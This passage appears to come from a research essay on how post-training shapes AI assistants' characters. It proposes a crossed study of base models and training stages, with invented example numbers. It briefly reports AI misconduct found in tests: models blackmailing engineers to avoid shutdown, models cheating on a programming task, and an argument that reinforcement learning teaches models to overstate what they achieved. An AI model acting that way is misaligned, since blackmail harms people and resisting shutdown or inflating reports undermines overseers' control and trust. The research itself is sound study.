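The trained characters were much harder to recognise in the emails, though recognition was still well above chance. A further check, in which the models drafted emails without the tools and agent instructions, showed that most of the drop in recognition came from the agent setting and some from the emails themselves. An effect from the emails makes sense, since even a sarcastic person may write a plain email at work.

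Part of the drop could also come from classifier error. The classifier was trained to recognise the characters in chat replies, so it may miss sarcasm that looks different in an email. Human ratings of the emails would show how much character was actually lost. The models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and commercial training is far more extensive.

Still, Anthropic has reported similar trouble with its own models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

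Some kinds of training carry over to new situations better than others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in tests built on fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model on similar dilemmas improved its test score but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

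Training a model on synthetic documents before fine-tuning can change what it learns from the fine-tuning examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this after pretraining, using documents that discussed a Model Spec. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which Spec their documents had discussed. Companies could therefore use the same fine-tuning examples and still get models with different values. It is less clear how long such effects last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that earlier work, including Tice and colleagues', had not tested whether they survive the training used for leading reasoning models.

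When a trained character fades outside chat, the model doesn't necessarily fall back on a character shared by every company's models. The email test can't show what replaced the trained characters, because the classifier had to choose among the 11 characters and had no option for an ordinary assistant. If the models did return to their original manners, those three manners were noticeably different. Llama's drift with the distressed user shows that an unfamiliar situation can also move a model further from its default.

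Training on agent tasks could make models alike in another way, if companies use similar tasks and similarly flawed grading. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that poor incentives in reinforcement learning teach models to seem successful on work that is hard to check, and that character training hasn't overcome the problem. Two assistants that sound different in chat might then both tend to overstate what they had achieved. To find out, researchers would need to give different companies' models the same agent tasks and compare how they report failures as well as how they sound.

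## Designing a study that separates the causes

The character-training experiments started from finished assistants, whose earlier training could have influenced the results. A study of causes needs to start with base models instead and give each one every kind of training under test. This is called a crossed design, and it shows whether a finished model's character depends more on its base model or on what its training rewarded.

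### Base models and training

The base models should have published pretraining data, and at least one should have no text from after November 2022, to help rule out copying. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning affects skills, used only base models because an existing assistant has already been fine-tuned with an unknown recipe. The same reason applies here. Two base models would be too few, even with many training runs on each, because repeated runs wouldn't show how a third model would respond.

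All the base models should get the same SFT examples, preferably ones that people wrote. If the examples differed between models, researchers could mistake their effect for an effect of pretraining. In *Value Drifts*, base models fine-tuned on WildChat, whose answers came from GPT-3.5, mostly became neutral on topics such as immigration, while those fine-tuned on Alpaca, a synthetic set, more often took the supporting side. The examples leaned the same way, as 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

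After SFT, the study makes at least three versions of each model. One is preference-trained towards a sober character, one towards a lively character, and one gets no preference training. The first two can train on the same pairs of answers, with the preference labels reversed between them. *Value Drifts* did this with political positions, using 9,453 prompts that each had one supporting and one opposing answer. Reversing the labels keeps the topics and the amount of training the same, so only the direction of the preference differs.

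The study would benefit from testing more than one preference-training algorithm. When *Value Drifts* rewarded support for immigration in a small Llama model, the probability of a supportive answer shifted by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, a related method. It didn't shift at all with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF, probably because of the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Researchers who used only PPO with the same penalty might have concluded that preference training can't change a model's values.

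RLHF adds a further complication because a reward model usually starts out as a language model and can keep some of that model's biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma, including two that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model of this pair gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest to "Freedom".

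Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, all on the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Reducing it further took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found more convergence. Its reward models started with different biases about ethnic groups and ended up with similar ones after training. The preference data may have been more relevant to those biases than to love and freedom. To be safe, the study should train every base model against the same reward model, or vary the reward model as a separate factor.

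### Measurement

Researchers should test the models at many checkpoints, especially early in training, because a few evenly spaced ones could miss most of the change. In *Value Drifts*, one Llama model had nearly completed its move towards neutral answers after 9% of SFT. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found the largest changes in the first quarter of preference training.

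The base models' scores are only a rough starting point, because the worked examples in their prompts have their own style. Testing the models with two sets of examples, one with formatting and one without, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did, would show how much the formatting affects the scores.

The scores for character should come from replies to ordinary requests that don't name a trait. Several model judges should rate the replies, along with people who don't know which model wrote them. People need to rate replies from every version, because a scoring method can work for some models and fail for others. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of detecting hedging, a search for phrases like "perhaps" and "it seems" and a model judge's verdicts.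 On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two methods' agreement was 0.70 for four companies' models, 0.38 for different versions of one Llama model and 0.14 for versions of a Qwen model.

A group of people should answer the same requests, to show whether a gap between two models is large by human standards. Murthy and colleagues compared some of their models with people in this way, using scenarios from an earlier study of politeness. In one scenario, someone asks an expert baker for an opinion on a cake that the baker privately gives one star. The respondent chooses from eight replies, such as "not amazing".

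Finally, researchers should repeat every training run with a different random seed, which changes details like the order of the examples. When Itzhak and colleagues did this, some runs showed almost none of a bias that was strong in others, even with the same model and data.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers score playfulness from 0 to 100 and train two base models towards each of two characters. The numbers are invented.

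| | Base model A | Base model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| After training towards a sober character | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| After training towards a lively character | 71 | 66 | 5 |

The average effect of the base model is the gap between A and B, averaged over the two characters:

$$\frac{(22-20)+(71-66)}{2} = 3.5$$

The average effect of the target is the gap between the lively and sober versions, averaged over the two base models:

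$$\frac{(71-22)+(66-20)}{2} = 47.5$$

Training almost erased the starting difference between the two models, and each took on the character it was trained towards. If the researchers had trained only towards the sober character, they might have concluded that preference training makes models sober. The lively versions show that the same method can also make both models lively.

The versions without preference training show which stage closed the gap. If they scored 44 and 40, SFT had already closed most of it, and preference training then raised or lowered both scores together. If they scored 58 and 31, preference training closed nearly all of it.

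Repeated runs show which effects could be due to chance. Suppose there are three runs for each of the four combinations, and scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 4. Each average effect then compares six runs with six others, so its standard error is

$$4 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}+\frac{1}{6}} \approx 2.3$$

For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error, or about 6.5 points here. *The Free-Recipe Limit* uses the same multiple. The target's effect is well above this threshold, but the base model's 3.5-point effect could easily be chance. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 11 runs per combination, or 44 in total.

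If the sober versions had instead scored 50 and 22 and the lively ones 75 and 45, the average effect would have been 29 points for the base model and 24 for the target. Training would have changed both models but left nearly all of the original difference between them.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training as such | Models become orderly and mild even when the preferred answers are lively | Lively training works as well as sober training |
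| Agreeing rewards | Models with the same target become alike, and models with opposite targets move apart | Models with the same target stay as different as before, or models with opposite targets end up alike |
| Pretraining | A little SFT that teaches only how to answer brings out the same character in every base model | Base models show different characters after that SFT |
| Copying | A model takes on the manner of the model that wrote its examples or judged its answers | The familiar character is just as strong when people wrote and judged everything and the base model saw no chatbot text |
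| Measurement artefact | The likeness shrinks when people replace model judges, or is no greater than the likeness between people | People who don't know the source find the models much more alike than human writers |

The hypothetical result counts against the first explanation and supports the second. A weaker version of the first could still be true if preference training produces a sober character more easily than a lively one. The checkpoints would show whether training for a lively character took longer to change the models by the same amount.

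A large effect of the base model would be evidence of lasting *differences* from pretraining, not of a shared character.

Researchers can test for copying by keeping the prompts the same and changing the source of the answers. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an experiment like this, in which the base version of Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, was trained on four sets of answers to 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data. One set came from OLMo's data, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the others.

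The finished Gemini 3 Flash sometimes expresses doubt that the year is 2026. The new versions did the same when Gemini had written their training answers, but not when the answers came from OLMo's data. A tendency to blackmail someone in a contrived test also depended on who wrote the answers. But the writer made little difference to how often the model expressed distress when users kept telling it that it was wrong. This was less common with OLMo's prompts, whoever had answered them, and the base model seemed to matter too. Because one assistant's traits can have different causes, the study should report each trait separately as well as an overall score for likeness.

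The experiment also suggests that when several causes can produce the same trait, replacing one with training that opposes the trait is a better test than removing it. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, the Gemini or OLMo answer mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts from the Gemini-written set hardly reduced the model's confusion about the year, but replacing their answers with OLMo's did reduce it. The other Gemini answers were apparently enough to cause the confusion unless the training data also included answers that counteracted it. Likewise, training a model towards a lively character is a better test of preference training than leaving that stage out.

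### Studies that already cross base models and training

Several studies have used part of this design. Itzhak and colleagues combined two base models with two SFT sets and found that the base model had more influence on cognitive biases. Murthy and colleagues combined two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with two sets of preference data and two algorithms, DPO and PPO. They described each model's choices in the politeness scenarios with a formula for the value of a reply:

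$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

The three terms stand for giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and showing the listener which of those aims the speaker cares about. The weights that best fit a model's choices describe how it balances honesty and kindness.

Both models generally put more weight on kindness when trained on preference data that emphasised harmlessness than when trained on data that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, whichever dataset and algorithm were used. The two models' overall profiles didn't converge, although they did on one related measure under PPO. The lasting difference can't confidently be attributed to pretraining, because both models had already been through their companies' post-training.

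Base models kept more of their differences in these two studies than in the invented example, perhaps partly because neither study trained its models towards a particular character. *Open Character Training* did, and its three models became much more alike. The starting model probably has less effect on a trait when the training examples address that trait more directly.

In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind researchers also left out the later stages of training, applying only SFT to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of misconduct, refusals and cheating on a programming task, the results were very similar to those of the commercial models. This is strong evidence that Gemini's later training adds little to these behaviours. However, the tests didn't measure warmth or playfulness, and the researchers don't claim that the result holds for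 other companies' models. Preference training could also have affected the results indirectly if earlier Gemini models wrote some of the SFT examples.

### Using existing open models

Researchers who can't afford to train models can compare ones that others have released, for example several fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's own assistant, two stages of Tülu 3, and a version that DeepSeek trained on its R1 model's reasoning. One model replied to a forum post and a second replied to the first, over 1.6 million exchanges.

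The version trained on R1's reasoning changed its behavior the most depending on its partner. It hedged in 34% of its replies to another copy of itself, but in only 16% of its replies to the Tülu versions. That 18-point gap was larger than any difference in hedging between four companies' models in the same kind of exchange.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much groups of three models differed in their use of phrases for hedging, disagreeing and correcting mistakes, where 0 means no difference. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google scored 0.034. Three versions of Llama (Meta's, one Tülu version and the R1 version) scored 0.251, but the score fell to 0.005 when a second Tülu version replaced the R1 version. Post-training can make models built on the same base differ more than models from three companies, but this result depended on the unusual R1 version. The measure is also rough, since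 the phrase search worked poorly for disagreements and corrections.

The other approach is to apply one training recipe to several base models and compare the results. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model on R1's reasoning, and that version hedged in 19% to 20% of its replies regardless of its partner. The same kind of training seems to have made Llama's hedging depend on its partner, but not Qwen's, although the phrase search was least reliable for Qwen.

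Some existing models form a two-by-two comparison of base model and fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues used versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned on either Tülu 2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. These comparisons require no new fine-tuning, but the developers may have used different training settings even when they used the same data.

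*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that combining results from many model families gives an average effect across training recipes, which may not match the effect of any one of them. If preference training made one company's model 20 points more playful and another's 20 points less playful, the average effect would be zero, even though the training had changed both models a great deal. Researchers should therefore report the result for each family as well as the average.

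### What companies would need to disclose

Outsiders can't run the crossed study on commercial models, but companies could reveal enough for others to test parts of it. It would be most useful to know how each model behaves after each of pretraining, SFT and preference training. A company could show this without releasing weights by giving each checkpoint the same public set of prompts and publishing the replies. Google DeepMind did something similar when it compared SFT-only and finished models, though it published scores for tests it chose itself.

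Companies would also need to say who or what wrote the SFT examples, who or what judged the preference pairs, and what instructions the judges received. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the models are alike because companies aimed for the same character or because the models learned from the same people or models. An estimate of how much chatbot text the pretraining data contains would help test for indirect copying.

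Zhang and colleagues recommend recording separately the base model, the post-training recipe and the settings in use, since turning reasoning on or off can change how a model behaves. The effect differs from case to case. When Karouzos and colleagues turned off reasoning in OLMo 3 Think, its answers became less accurate on hard tasks but generally no more varied, so in that case the lack of variety came from training rather than from reasoning before answering.

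### How the study could mislead

The study would probably have to use small models, which may not respond to training as large ones do. Christian and colleagues compared finished Gemma and Llama models of many sizes and found that the difference between the two families' preferences for "Love" or "Freedom" generally grew with size. A study of small models could therefore underestimate how much the base model matters. A small model may also fail to show a trait only because it isn't capable enough. Google DeepMind suspects this is why OLMo 3 didn't blackmail anyone, since it almost never noticed the opportunity.

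Light training could cause the opposite error, because commercial post-training could erase differences that survive a lighter version. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues trained a small add-on instead of the whole model and cut one SFT set from 15 million examples to 350,000. Training some models for longer would show whether the effect of the base model keeps shrinking.

Using several lively and several sober target characters would make the result depend less on one unlucky choice of character. If a lively assistant is rarer in pretraining text than a sober one, training a model to be lively might fail only because the training was too short, much as a single example failed to teach Fortier and colleagues' model an unlikely metaphor. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that preference training always produces sober assistants.

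Narrow prompts can hide a character or exaggerate it. Christian and colleagues mostly studied one-word answers, Murthy and colleagues offered eight fixed replies, and Fortier and colleagues tested metaphors on five topics. Such tests are easy to score, but a model that has learned to joke in small talk may still answer a tax question soberly. If all the test prompts resembled the training prompts, the target would seem to matter more than it does on other prompts. The study should include practical questions, emotional conversations and agent tasks that are absent from the training data, and report results for each separately.
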